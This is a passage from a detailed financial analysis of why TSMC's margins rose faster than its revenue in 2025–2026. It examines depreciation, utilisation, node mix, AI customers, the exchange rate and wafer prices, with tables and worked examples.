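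Huang gave no figure for either on TSMC's April call, but the company's 2025 capacity of more than 17 million wafers allows a rough check on utilisation. First-quarter shipments, multiplied by four, come to 13.0 million wafers for 2025, or 77% of 17 million, and 16.7 million for 2026, or 98%. Neither percentage is a true utilisation rate, because capacity was above 17 million and probably grew in 2026, and wafers shipped in one quarter may have been made in the previous one. Still, it is clear enough that utilisation rose, because the method alone is unlikely to produce a change this large.

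TSMC's equipment also grew much less than its output. The original cost of its machinery in use, as recorded on the balance sheet, rose by only 3.6% in the year to March 2026, while wafer shipments rose by 28.1%. Fuller factories and higher productivity must explain much of the difference, but the accounts don't show how much each contributed. The comparison is also rough, because machines of different ages and nodes produce very different numbers of wafers for the same money.

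Some of the spare capacity was probably in the older factories. Revenue from nodes older than 7-nanometre grew by 27% over the year, and revenue from 65-nanometre, a technology about two decades old, grew by 44%. Higher prices could account for part of this growth. Any additional wafers would have added little or no depreciation, because most equipment for such old nodes was fully depreciated long ago.

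TSMC's annual report describes how the company tries to raise output per machine. A wafer goes through many hundreds of steps and returns to some types of machine repeatedly, so waiting and transport can waste substantial capacity. One project extends the automated wafer transport system to connect separate factory areas, so a batch can go to a free machine in another area when the nearest one is busy. Another project uses AI in the dispatching system, the software that selects the next batch for each machine. TSMC also uses machine learning to detect equipment faults and inspect wafers for defects, which can reduce idle time and scrap.

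TSMC can also move capacity between nodes. Wei said in April that the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre nodes were sharing spare capacity. Many types of machine can work on more than one node, and using them where demand is strongest keeps them busy.

All of this is plausible and consistent with the accounts, but it comes from the company. TSMC doesn't publish figures on wafers per machine or on transport and waiting times that outsiders could use to check it.

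### Research and overheads

Operating expenses fell from 10.2% of revenue to 8.3%, which added 1.9 points to operating margin, on top of the gain in gross margin.

| Operating expense | Q1 2025, share of revenue | Q1 2026, share of revenue | Change, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Research and development | 6.7% | 6.0% | −0.8 |
| General and administrative | 3.0% | 1.9% | −1.0 |
| Marketing | 0.4% | 0.4% | −0.1 |
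| Total | 10.2% | 8.3% | −1.9 |

Staff costs within operating expenses rose by 20%, or NT$8.1 billion, which was nearly all of the NT$8.8 billion increase. Depreciation on laboratories and offices rose by NT$0.6 billion, and amortisation rose slightly. All other operating expenses were NT$32.8 billion in both quarters.

TSMC describes the decline in the ratio as operating leverage, which is reasonable for administration, because a company doesn't need 35% more accountants to bill customers for 35% more. Research is different because TSMC chooses how much to spend on it. That spending doesn't depend on how many wafers the company sells this quarter, but it has to continue for TSMC to have a new node ready every few years.

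TSMC spent 6.0% of its revenue on research in the first quarter, which its own plans suggest was unusually low. Its annual report puts the research budget for 2026 at around 7% of the year's revenue. At 7%, research would have cost another NT$11.6 billion in the first quarter, and operating income would have grown by 59.0% instead of 61.9%. But the budget dates from early in the year, and if sales exceed the company's expectations, the same spending will be a smaller share of revenue.

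### What if depreciation had kept pace with sales?

If all of TSMC's costs had grown by 35.1%, as its revenue did, its operating income would have been NT$108.9 billion lower. That amount accounts for the whole 26.7-point gap between operating income growth and revenue growth, and the table divides it by type of cost.

| Cost | Difference from growth in line with revenue, NT$ billion | Effect on operating income growth, points |
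|---|---:|---:|
| Depreciation in cost of revenue | +67.1 | +16.5 |
| Staff in cost of revenue | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| Other cost of revenue, including amortisation | +24.5 | +6.0 |
| Operating expenses | +21.1 | +5.2 |
| Other operating items | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| Total | +108.9 | +26.7 |

If factory depreciation had grown as fast as sales and nothing else had changed, it would have been NT$218.4 billion instead of NT$151.4 billion, and operating income would have risen by about 45% instead of 62%. Depreciation therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the gap between operating income growth and sales growth.

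Depreciation need not grow as fast as sales, because a factory needs more machines to make more wafers but not to charge more for them. If depreciation had grown by 28.1%, like shipments, operating income would have risen by 48%. If depreciation had stayed at its early-2025 level, operating income would have risen by 59%. The end of depreciation on old machines therefore added only two or three percentage points directly. Its larger effect was to offset depreciation on new machines, so TSMC could expand without increasing the total charge.

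## Did the shift to newer chips raise the margin?

The shift to newer chips does not appear to explain the higher margin. Wafers made on newer nodes sell for more, and TSMC is selling more of them. Its most advanced chips brought in most of the new revenue, but their share of sales hardly changed over the year. 3-nanometre, the node that gained the most share, still had a gross margin below the company's average.

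### Revenue by node

The notes to TSMC's first-quarter accounts divide wafer revenue by node. The growth rates and shares below are calculations from the unrounded amounts.

| Node | Q1 2025, NT$ billion | Q1 2026, NT$ billion | Growth | Share, Q1 2025 | Share, Q1 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-nanometre | 160.2 | 246.0 | 53.5% | 22.4% | 25.4% |
| 5-nanometre | 254.4 | 351.2 | 38.0% | 35.6% | 36.3% |
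| 7-nanometre | 108.2 | 128.8 | 19.1% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| 16-nanometre | 47.3 | 64.3 | 35.9% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 28-nanometre | 52.7 | 69.4 | 31.7% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| 40/45-nanometre | 20.3 | 24.3 | 19.6% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 65-nanometre | 26.6 | 38.3 | 44.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| All other nodes | 44.3 | 45.8 | 3.3% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Total | 714.0 | 968.1 | 35.6% | 100% | 100% |

The advanced nodes, 7-nanometre and newer, accounted for 80% of the added wafer revenue. Revenue from 5-nanometre rose the most, by NT$97 billion, followed by 3-nanometre at NT$86 billion. However, the advanced nodes' share of wafer revenue rose only from 73.2% in early 2025 to 75.0% a year later. Some older nodes kept pace with total wafer revenue, while 7-nanometre grew only about half as fast.

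A change in node mix affects the average margin as follows:

effect of node mix = sum over all nodes of (change in share of revenue × earlier gross margin)

Together, the nodes that gained share gained 3.9 percentage points, nearly all of it in 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre. If those nodes had a gross margin of 100% and the nodes that lost share had a margin of zero, the shift would have raised the average margin on wafers by 3.9 points, about half of the 7.4-point rise in TSMC's gross margin. If the gap between the two groups' margins was 20 points, which is still large, the effect would be 0.8 points.

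This limit doesn't cover changes within a line of the table. Each line includes several versions of a node, and TSMC doesn't publish the revenue or margin for each version. A move from an early version of 5-nanometre to a more profitable one would raise the margin without changing any of the shares.

### How a node's margin changes with age

The shift to newer chips could even have lowered the margin, because a new node usually has a lower margin than an old one. A hypothetical production line shows why. Each wafer sells for 100 and costs 20 in materials and power. Staff and other fixed costs are 500 a month, and depreciation is 2,000 a month until TSMC has written off the machines.

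| Stage | Wafers a month | Revenue | Depreciation | Other costs | Gross margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Launch | 35 | 3,500 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 9% |
| Full production | 75 | 7,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 47% |
| Machines written off | 75 | 7,500 | 0 | 2,000 | 73% |

Real nodes also gain as yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, improves. Yield tends to be low at first, when engineers are still finding the causes of defects, so the factory scraps more of its work. As yield improves, customers get more usable chips from each wafer, which makes the wafer more valuable to them without costing TSMC more to make.

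The launch stage is becoming more expensive. In January 2026, Huang said the equipment and buildings needed to produce 1,000 wafers a month cost substantially more for 2-nanometre chips than for 3-nanometre chips, and would cost even more for A14. Each new node therefore starts with more depreciation to spread over its first wafers.

On the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Sunny Lin of UBS said a new node usually lowers TSMC's gross margin by two to three percentage points for its first seven or eight quarters, and asked whether 2-nanometre would do the same. Huang replied that the time a node takes to reach the company's average margin had become "less meaningful" because that average had generally been rising.

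The 3-nanometre node illustrates his point. It entered volume production in late 2022, and on its October and January calls TSMC expected the node's gross margin to reach the company average sometime in 2026. In April, TSMC narrowed this to the second half of the year. That would be the node's 16th or 17th quarter, so it would have taken about twice as long as the old yardstick. But the average itself has risen. A node with a 60% gross margin would have been slightly above it in the third quarter of 2025 and six points below it in the first quarter of 2026. The delay therefore doesn't mean that 3-nanometre was unprofitable.

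The forecast means that 3-nanometre's margin was below the 66.2% average in the first quarter. If it was 10 points lower than the margin on TSMC's other wafers, the three points of share that 3-nanometre gained would have reduced the average by about 0.3 points. But that share came mainly from 7-nanometre and some of the oldest nodes, and if those earned even less than 3-nanometre, the shift raised the average slightly. TSMC doesn't publish margins by node, so the direction is uncertain, but the effect was small either way.

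Newer chips could have raised the margin more by becoming cheaper to make. Huang said in October that 3-nanometre was reducing the company's margin by less and less. Because 3-nanometre made up a quarter of wafer revenue, a 10-point improvement in its margin would raise the average margin on wafers by about 2.5 points, far more than the change in its share could. Such an improvement would come largely from lower depreciation per wafer, so it can't be counted separately from the fall in depreciation relative to sales.

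### Similar mix, different margin

Quarterly figures allow another test. The table uses TSMC's rounded shares, which are shares of wafer revenue for the nodes and of total revenue for high-performance computing (HPC). The second-quarter figures come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

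| Quarter | 2 nm | 3 nm | 5 nm | 7 nm | All advanced nodes | HPC | Gross margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 2025 | – | 22% | 36% | 15% | 73% | 59% | 58.8% |
| Q3 2025 | – | 23% | 37% | 14% | 74% | 57% | 59.5% |
| Q4 2025 | – | 28% | 35% | 14% | 77% | 55% | 62.3% |
| Q1 2026 | – | 25% | 36% | 13% | 74% | 61% | 66.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 3% | 30% | 33% | 11% | 77% | 66% | 67.7% |
| Q3 2026 | 8% | 33% | 28% | 10% | 79% | 68% | 66.4% |

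TSMC's gross margin rose 6.7 percentage points between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 without a noticeable shift towards newer nodes.

In the last part of that rise, from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the 3-nanometre share fell from 28% to 25% while gross margin rose by 3.9 points. If selling more of the newest chips had been raising the margin, the margin should have fallen, or at least risen more slowly. Because 3-nanometre has a below-average margin, its smaller share may have helped a little. But it could explain the whole increase only if the 3-nanometre margin were more than 100 points below that of the other nodes, which is not credible.

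Huang cited fuller factories, cost savings and a weaker NT dollar, but the mix of customers also changed that quarter. TSMC reported that smartphone revenue fell by 11% and HPC revenue rose by 20%. The fall in smartphone revenue may be why 3-nanometre lost share, since phone processors are among the main products made on it.

If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3-nanometre revenue stayed close to NT$250 billion and revenue from the other nodes rose by about 12%. Many of the machines used for those other nodes were already fully depreciated, so the extra sales would have added relatively little to costs. This fits the jump in margin better than a shift to newer chips does, although higher prices could also account for some of the extra revenue.

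TSMC's own explanations also suggest that newer chips didn't raise the margin. "Technology mix" is one of Huang's six factors, but he didn't cite it for the rise in gross margin on any of the four calls from October 2025 to July 2026. He credited cost reduction and higher utilisation every time, and the exchange rate twice. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall in margin in the third quarter of 2026 to larger shipments of 2-nanometre chips, a newer node.

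### Are AI customers more profitable?

TSMC also divides its revenue by what the chips are for. From the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, HPC revenue grew by 41% and smartphone revenue by 26%. The other categories in the table are much smaller.

| Use | Q1 2025, NT$ billion | Q1 2026, NT$ billion | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-performance computing | 493.2 | 694.7 | 40.9% |
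| Smartphones | 233.6 | 294.1 | 25.9% |
| Internet of things | 38.7 | 61.6 | 59.1% |
| Automotive | 43.0 | 46.6 | 8.3% |
| Digital consumer electronics | 11.6 | 12.0 | 4.2% |
| Others | 19.1 | 25.0 | 30.9% |

HPC accounted for 68% of the added revenue, so the AI boom clearly matters to TSMC's sales. Its effect on the margin is harder to see, because the cost of a wafer depends on how TSMC makes it, whatever the customer uses the chips for. TSMC can make an AI accelerator and a phone processor on the same node with the same machines. It said in April that customers in smartphones, HPC, cars and connected devices such as sensors all use its 3-nanometre technology.

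AI data centres also need chips made on much older nodes. Wei said in July that their power-management chips, which use nodes such as 90-nanometre and 0.18-micron (180-nanometre), were in short supply. Strong AI sales therefore don't necessarily mean a shift to the newest technology, and HPC growth should not be treated as a measure of 3-nanometre growth.

Packaging also complicates the comparison, because the node figures cover only wafers, while the figures by use cover all of TSMC's revenue, including the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need. If packaging earns a lower margin than wafers, an AI customer that buys both could bring in more profit than a phone company but at a lower margin. However, wafers' share of revenue hardly changed over the year, going from 85.1% in early 2025 to 85.4% in early 2026.

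HPC's share of revenue rose 2.5 points, from 58.8% to 61.3%. Even if the gross margin on HPC sales were 20 points higher than on everything else, this shift would have added only half a point to the overall gross margin. The quarterly figures don't show a close link either. HPC fell from 57% of revenue to 55% in the fourth quarter of 2025, when gross margin rose 2.8 points, and it rose to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, when gross margin fell.

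AI customers could still have raised the margin indirectly. Their orders help fill factories, and a shortage makes it easier for TSMC to charge more. Both effects would also raise the margin on chips for other uses, so they wouldn't depend on a change in the mix of customers.

### New chips on old machines

Converting 5-nanometre equipment and sharing spare capacity between nodes can both raise 3-nanometre output without a full set of new machines, and so without the usual jump in depreciation.

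Conversion moves a machine from one node to another for the long term. Neighbouring nodes share many steps, such as adding material, printing a pattern and etching away the excess. Engineers still have to adjust the machines to the new process, and TSMC may need to buy extra machines for the steps that differ.

Sharing is more flexible. TSMC doesn't describe it in detail, but presumably a factory with idle machines carries out some steps for a busier node, then returns to its own work when demand changes.

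Reusing older machines can greatly reduce depreciation. Suppose a complete set of new 3-nanometre machines costs NT$20 billion. Depreciated over five years, it adds NT$1 billion to costs each quarter. If TSMC can instead fill 80% of the set with 5-nanometre machines it has already fully depreciated, it needs only NT$4 billion of new equipment. That adds NT$0.2 billion of depreciation a quarter, plus the cost of conversion.

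When TSMC converts 5-nanometre machines to make 3-nanometre wafers, it gives up the 5-nanometre wafers they could have made. Conversion therefore raises profit only if the 3-nanometre wafers are worth more or the machines would otherwise have been idle. Despite these conversions, revenue from 5-nanometre wafers grew by 38% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

Reusing machines matters more when new factories can't open in time. TSMC says it has historically stopped adding capacity to a node once it reached the planned amount, but it made an exception for 3-nanometre because of AI demand. In April it announced plans to produce 3-nanometre chips at additional fabs in Tainan in the first half of 2027, Arizona in the second half of 2027 and Japan in 2028, so none of them could supply wafers in 2026. TSMC also plans to close two old fabs, which process 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, and use the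 space to support its newest technologies.

The later quarters are consistent with large-scale conversion. If wafers still made up about 85% of revenue, 3-nanometre revenue rose from NT$246 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about NT$420 billion in the third, while 5-nanometre revenue stayed near NT$350 billion. New machines in existing fabs, higher prices and sales from inventory could explain part of the difference.

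Conversion may also help explain why gross margin rose to 67.7% in the second quarter even as 3-nanometre grew to 30% of wafer revenue. A newer node's effect on the margin depends partly on how old its machines are. TSMC can make some of its additional 3-nanometre chips on equipment that is already fully depreciated, whereas 2-nanometre production is starting in new factories with most of their depreciation still to come.

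## Did the exchange rate help or hurt?

The exchange rate lowered TSMC's gross margin compared with a year earlier but raised it compared with the previous quarter. According to TSMC, a US dollar bought an average of NT$31.59 in the first quarter of 2026, 3.9% less than a year earlier but 1.9% more than the NT$31.01 of the previous quarter. TSMC sells in US dollars and pays most of its costs in NT dollars, so it earns more when the US dollar is strong.

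### How a currency moves a margin

Suppose a foundry sells a wafer for US$1,000 and spends NT$12,000 to make it. At NT$30 to the US dollar, revenue is NT$30,000 and the gross margin is 60%. If the NT dollar weakens to NT$33, the same US$1,000 becomes NT$33,000 in revenue, the cost stays at NT$12,000, and the gross margin rises to 63.6%.

When all costs are in NT dollars, the general rule is:

new cost share of revenue = old cost share × (old exchange rate ÷ new exchange rate)

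For small movements, the effect on gross margin simplifies to:

change in gross margin, in points ≈ percentage rise in the US dollar × (cost of revenue ÷ revenue)

Given TSMC's cost shares, a 1% rise in the US dollar would have added 0.41 percentage points to gross margin in early 2025 and 0.34 points a year later.

The exchange rate's effect on margin shrinks as margins rise, because costs are a smaller share of revenue. A company with no costs would have a margin of 100% at any exchange rate. Profit in NT dollars remains sensitive to the exchange rate, however. If costs stay fixed, a 1% rise in the US dollar adds 1% to revenue and about 1.5% to gross profit at TSMC's early-2026 margin, compared with 1.7% at its margin a year earlier.

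### TSMC's own estimate

In July 2025, Huang said on TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that a 1% rise in the NT dollar reduces the company's revenue in NT dollars by 1% and its gross margin by about 0.4 points. In the second quarter of 2025, the average exchange rate fell 5.6%, from NT$32.88 to NT$31.05 per US dollar, which he said reduced gross margin by 2.2 points.

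His estimate is close to the formula's 0.41 points for that quarter, but the formula assumes all costs are in NT dollars. Huang said on the same call that only about 75% of the cost of goods sold was in NT dollars. If the other 25% moves with the US dollar, the effect should be about 0.31 points.

TSMC doesn't explain the difference, but its accounting may be part of the reason. When a factory in Taiwan buys a machine in euros or US dollars, the accounts record the price in NT dollars, and later currency movements don't change the depreciation. Inventory has a similar effect for a shorter time. TSMC holds around 80 days of inventory, so it makes many of the wafers it sells with materials bought at the previous quarter's exchange rate. In both cases, a change in the exchange rate takes time to affect TSMC's foreign costs in NT dollars.

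TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* gives a similar figure for operating margin, which falls by about 0.4 points when the US dollar weakens by 1%. Total costs were about 54% of revenue in 2024, so the formula would give 0.54 points if all of them were in NT dollars and 0.41 if 75% were. The report's figure does fit the 75% share.

A stronger NT dollar also lowers margins at other Taiwanese foundries. Vanguard International Semiconductor (VIS), in which TSMC owned 28% at the end of March 2026, had a gross margin of 30.1% in early 2025. TrendForce reports that a 1% rise in the NT dollar would lower that margin by about 0.5 percentage points, more than at TSMC, as expected for a company with a lower margin. The estimate for UMC, another lower-margin foundry, is only about 0.4 points, because the effect also depends on the currencies in which a company sells and pays its costs.

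TSMC's estimate that it loses 0.4 points for each 1% fall in the US dollar is now too high. The dollar fell 3.9% over the year to early 2026, which implies a loss of 1.6 points. But even if every cost had been in NT dollars, the loss could not have exceeded 1.3 points, because costs had become a much smaller share of revenue.

### Compared with a year earlier

At the early-2025 exchange rate, TSMC's first-quarter sales of US$35.9 billion would have been worth about NT$1,180 billion, or NT$46 billion more than it reported. If its cost of revenue had stayed at NT$382.8 billion, gross margin would have been 67.6% instead of 66.2%, and would have risen 8.8 percentage points over the year instead of 7.4.

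The currency therefore narrowed the gap between profit growth and revenue growth. If the extra NT$46 billion had all been profit, taxed at the quarter's average rate, net income would have grown by 69% and revenue by about 41%, a gap of about 28 percentage points instead of the actual 23.2. Converting the published profit into US dollars doesn't show this effect, because it leaves the margin at 66.2%.

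The 67.6% gross margin is an upper bound because some costs would have risen too. If a quarter of the cost of revenue had moved with the US dollar, costs would have been almost NT$4 billion higher and gross margin would have been 67.2%. On that assumption, the exchange rate lowered TSMC's gross margin by 1.0 percentage point rather than 1.3.

Not all foreign costs follow the US dollar, though. From the end of March 2025 to the end of March 2026, the yen fell by about 9% against the NT dollar, while the euro rose by 2%, based on the closing rates in TSMC's accounts. A weaker yen makes Japanese materials and wages at the Kumamoto factory cheaper in NT dollars. An estimate based only on the US dollar rate would therefore understate how much those costs would rise if all the early-2025 exchange rates were restored.

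A stronger NT dollar also makes imported equipment cheaper, and more than half of TSMC's capital spending is in foreign currencies. A machine priced at US$100 million costs NT$3,288 million at the early-2025 rate and NT$3,159 million at the early-2026 rate. Spread over five years, the difference lowers depreciation by about NT$6 million a quarter. Profit therefore benefits only gradually, while the lower value of sales reduces it immediately.

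### Compared with the previous quarter

Gross margin rose by 3.9 points from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The US dollar's 1.9% gain accounts for about 0.7 of those points if all costs were in NT dollars, or 0.5 if three-quarters were. Huang was right to list a more favourable exchange rate among the causes, but at least 3.2 points came from other causes.

The currency had a larger effect one quarter earlier. TSMC reported that fourth-quarter revenue rose by 5.7% in NT dollars but only 1.9% in US dollars. Those growth rates imply that the average exchange rate rose from about NT$29.9 to NT$31.01 per US dollar. That change accounted for up to 1.5 points, or about half, of the 2.8-point rise in gross margin that quarter.

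The next table restates each quarter's gross margin at the early-2025 exchange rate of NT$32.88 to the US dollar. The first estimate assumes that all costs are in NT dollars, and the second assumes that 25% of them move with the US dollar.

| Quarter | NT dollars per US dollar | Reported gross margin | At NT$32.88, all costs in NT dollars | At NT$32.88, 75% of costs in NT dollars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
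| Q1 2025 | 32.88 | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Q2 2025 | 31.05 | 58.6% | 60.9% | 60.3% |
| Q3 2025 | about 29.9 | 59.5% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Q4 2025 | 31.01 | 62.3% | 64.5% | 63.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 31.59 | 66.2% | 67.6% | 67.2% |

At a constant exchange rate, the margin rose in every quarter, and 40% to 50% of the year's increase had come by the third quarter. The strong NT dollar hid these early gains, so the reported margin jumped late. Gradual improvements are therefore a more plausible cause than the reported margins suggest, although the largest rise still came in the last quarter.

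The exchange rate hardly changed in the second quarter of 2026, and TSMC's revenue grew by 12.0% in both currencies. Its gross margin still rose by 1.5 points, to 67.7%, so the margin could evidently keep rising without a favorable change in the exchange rate.

Exchange rates also affect how far TSMC beats its margin forecasts, since each forecast assumes a particular rate. For the third quarter of 2025, TSMC assumed NT$29 to the US dollar and forecast a gross margin of 55.5% to 57.5%. The actual margin was 3.0 percentage points above the midpoint, and the weaker NT dollar contributed about 1.2 of them. For the fourth quarter, TSMC assumed NT$30.6 and forecast 59% to 61%. The actual margin was 2.3 points above the midpoint, of which the exchange rate contributed about 0.5. In the first quarter of 2026, the margin was 2.2 points above the midpoint, and the exchange rate contributed almost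 none of that.

### Gains below operating income

The income statement also lists foreign-exchange gains separately. They were NT$6.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from NT$3.5 billion a year earlier. These gains come from money that TSMC holds, owes or is waiting to receive, and they do not affect gross margin.

For example, if TSMC ships US$100 million of wafers when the rate is NT$31.5, it records revenue of NT$3,150 million. Customers generally have about a month to pay, and if the rate has reached NT$32 by then, the payment is worth NT$3,200 million. The extra NT$50 million is a foreign-exchange gain. US dollar debts produce a loss instead when the US dollar rises.

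The US dollar ended the first quarter of 2026 about 2% higher than it started, at NT$32.06. This helped TSMC because it had more US dollar assets than US dollar debts. But losses on financial instruments, mainly contracts to sell US dollars in the future, offset most of the currency gain, as they had a year earlier. After those losses, the gain added only NT$1.1 billion to profit before tax, compared with NT$0.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The improvement of NT$0.6 billion added just over 0.1 percentage points to growth in profit before tax.

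### What hedging covers

A forward contract fixes the exchange rate for a future transaction. If TSMC agrees to sell US dollars at NT$31.5 and the market rate rises to NT$32, it loses NT$0.5 per US dollar on the contract but gains about the same amount on each US dollar it holds. If the rate falls, its profit on the contract offsets the loss on the US dollars it holds.

The amounts in TSMC's accounts suggest that it uses these contracts mainly to protect its existing balances. The table covers US dollar assets and debts held by group companies that keep their accounts in another currency. The net balances are calculated from unrounded amounts.

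| Date | Assets, US$ billion | Debts, US$ billion | Net balance, US$ billion | US dollars sold forward, US$ billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March 31, 2025 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| December 31, 2025 | 20.8 | 12.7 | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| March 31, 2026 | 19.0 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

On each date, the contracts were slightly larger than the net balance, so they offset nearly all of the risk on money TSMC already held or owed. They gave little protection for future sales, because the contracts outstanding at the end of March 2026 equaled only 19% of first-quarter revenue and were all due to end by June.

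These contracts did not meet the criteria for hedge accounting, which can record a hedge together with the item it protects. TSMC therefore reports gains on its balances in one line and losses on the contracts in another. The foreign-exchange line alone greatly overstates the currency's effect on profit.

Hedging gives TSMC only narrow protection against exchange-rate movements. In the company's risk test, a 10% adverse movement would have reduced first-quarter net income by only NT$0.6 billion after hedging, but the test covers only existing monetary assets and liabilities. If the US dollar had been 10% weaker throughout the quarter, revenue would have been NT$113 billion lower. Even if 25% of the cost of revenue had also fallen by 10%, operating income would have been about NT$104 billion, or 16%, lower.

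TSMC says it also hedges "certain forecasted transactions" and its investments in foreign subsidiaries. It hedges those investments with foreign-currency bank loans, since a fall in the foreign currency lowers the value of both the subsidiary and the debt. The effect was tiny in early 2026, when a NT$0.2 billion loss on the loans offset an equal gain on the subsidiaries.

The quarter's largest currency gain did not enter net income. Exchange-rate movements raised the net assets of TSMC's foreign operations by NT$53 billion when the company converted their accounts into NT dollars. Under accounting rules, this gain goes into other comprehensive income, which changes shareholders' equity but not profit.

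## How much came from higher prices?

Higher prices probably account for one to two points of the 7.4-point rise in TSMC's gross margin. This is an estimate because TSMC doesn't publish its prices, and a spokesperson told Reuters in July 2026 that the company does not comment on them. Its accounts do show that the average amount it received per wafer rose by 9.8% in US dollars over the year. Roughly half of that increase seems to have come from selling a larger proportion of expensive wafers, and the rest from charging more for the same types of wafer.

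### Revenue and cost per wafer

The averages below come from dividing the revenue and costs in TSMC's accounts by the wafers it shipped, 3.26 million in the first quarter of 2025 and 4.17 million a year later.

| Average per wafer | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue, US$ | 7,834 | 8,601 | +9.8% |
| Revenue, NT$ | 257,500 | 271,700 | +5.5% |
| Depreciation, NT$ | 49,600 | 36,300 | −26.9% |
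| Staff, NT$ | 14,700 | 17,200 | +16.9% |
| Other costs, NT$ | 41,800 | 38,200 | −8.5% |
| Total cost of revenue, NT$ | 106,100 | 91,700 | −13.6% |
| Gross profit, NT$ | 151,400 | 180,000 | +18.9% |

Gross profit per wafer rose by NT$28,600, with almost exactly half coming from higher revenue per wafer and half from lower cost. The lower cost raised gross margin much more, because gross margin is gross profit divided by revenue, and higher revenue per wafer increases both. At TSMC's margins, cutting NT$100 from the cost of a wafer raises gross margin between two and three times as much as adding NT$100 to its price.

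Revenue per wafer can rise without any price change if a foundry sells a larger share of expensive wafers. For example, a foundry that sells 10 wafers at US$20,000 and 90 at US$3,000 earns an average of US$4,700 per wafer. If it sells 15 of the expensive wafers and 85 of the cheap ones the next year, the average rises 18% to US$5,550.

TSMC's average revenue per wafer also rose in the fourth quarter of 2023. Tom's Hardware reported that it reached US$6,611, 22% more than a year earlier, although shipments had fallen by a fifth. The analyst Dan Nystedt attributed the increase to the start of 3-nanometre production.

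Packaging also distorts the average, because total revenue includes it but the wafer count doesn't. Wafer revenue alone rose 10.2%, from US$6,664 per wafer in early 2025 to US$7,342 a year later, so packaging and the other services slightly slowed the average's growth.

AMD has said that chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost 5% to 20% more than equivalent ones from Taiwan, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025). This premium raises revenue per wafer as Arizona's output grows, but it does little to raise the profit margin if it only covers the higher cost of manufacturing in the United States.

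### Reported price rises for 2026

TSMC raised its prices for advanced nodes at the start of 2026, mostly by less than 10%, according to press reports. The reports differ on the exact size of the increases and on which nodes they covered.

In October 2025, TrendForce relayed a report from Investor.com that prices for 3-, 4-, 5- and 7-nanometre wafers would rise by single-digit percentages in 2026, varying by customer. A month later, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Flags 3–5% Price Hikes for Sub-5nm in 2026* (2025) put the average increase at 3% to 5% for 5-nanometre and newer nodes, and said TSMC had been telling customers since September to expect four straight years of increases. By the end of December, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Raise Sub-3nm Prices 3-10% in 2026* (2025) was citing analysts who expected increases of 3% to 10%, depending on the node, from January 1. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese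 technology newspaper, citing sources at chip design companies, reported increases of 5% to 10%.

These reports are weaker confirmation than they may seem, because two of the three TrendForce articles draw on the same Taiwanese newspaper, the *Economic Daily News*, and none of the reports includes a contract or a price list. The sources at design companies are close to the customers who pay the prices, though. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), published after the quarter by a firm that models chip costs, also describes TSMC as raising prices every year.

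TSMC's public remarks are compatible with price increases of this size. In April, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether the company's profitability reflected its full value. Wei took this as a question about pricing and said that customers were partners and that TSMC did not change its prices "dramatically", which could easily allow for a rise of 5%.

Wafers made on the 3- and 5-nanometre nodes brought in 53% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter, or 64% with 7-nanometre included. A 5% price increase on all three nodes therefore raises total revenue by only about 3%.

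### What does a wafer cost?

Outsiders have also estimated the price of a wafer at each node. The table combines press reports and estimates from the research firm The Information Network, which appear in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expected to Charge $25,000 per 2nm Wafer*, with a price history from HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*. Two further figures are assumptions that researchers used to estimate the cost of AI chips, one from the research organisation Epoch AI's cost estimate for Nvidia's B200 and the other from *SPAD* (2025), a paper on specialised chips for running language models.

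| Node | Estimated price per wafer, US$ | Where the estimate appears |
|---|---:|---|
| 2-nanometre | 25,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2-nanometre | about 30,000 | TrendForce |
| 3-nanometre | 18,000–20,000 | HWCooling |
| 3-nanometre | 19,865 | Tom's Hardware |
| 3-nanometre | about 20,000, or 25,000–27,000 | TrendForce |
| 4-nanometre | 17,000 | Epoch AI |
| 4-nanometre | 20,000 | *SPAD* |
| 5-nanometre, in 2020 | 13,495 | Tom's Hardware |
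| 5-nanometre, in 2020 | 16,000 | HWCooling |
| 7-nanometre, in 2018 | 10,000 | HWCooling |
| 28-nanometre, in 2014 | 3,000 | HWCooling |

The highest price estimate for 3-nanometre is 50% above the lowest, and the two estimates for 5-nanometre in 2020 differ by 19%. Some of this variation is real, since each node has several versions and large customers may pay less. But the estimates are too far apart to detect a price rise of 5%. Comparing a 2024 estimate from one source with a 2026 estimate from another would mostly measure the difference between the sources.

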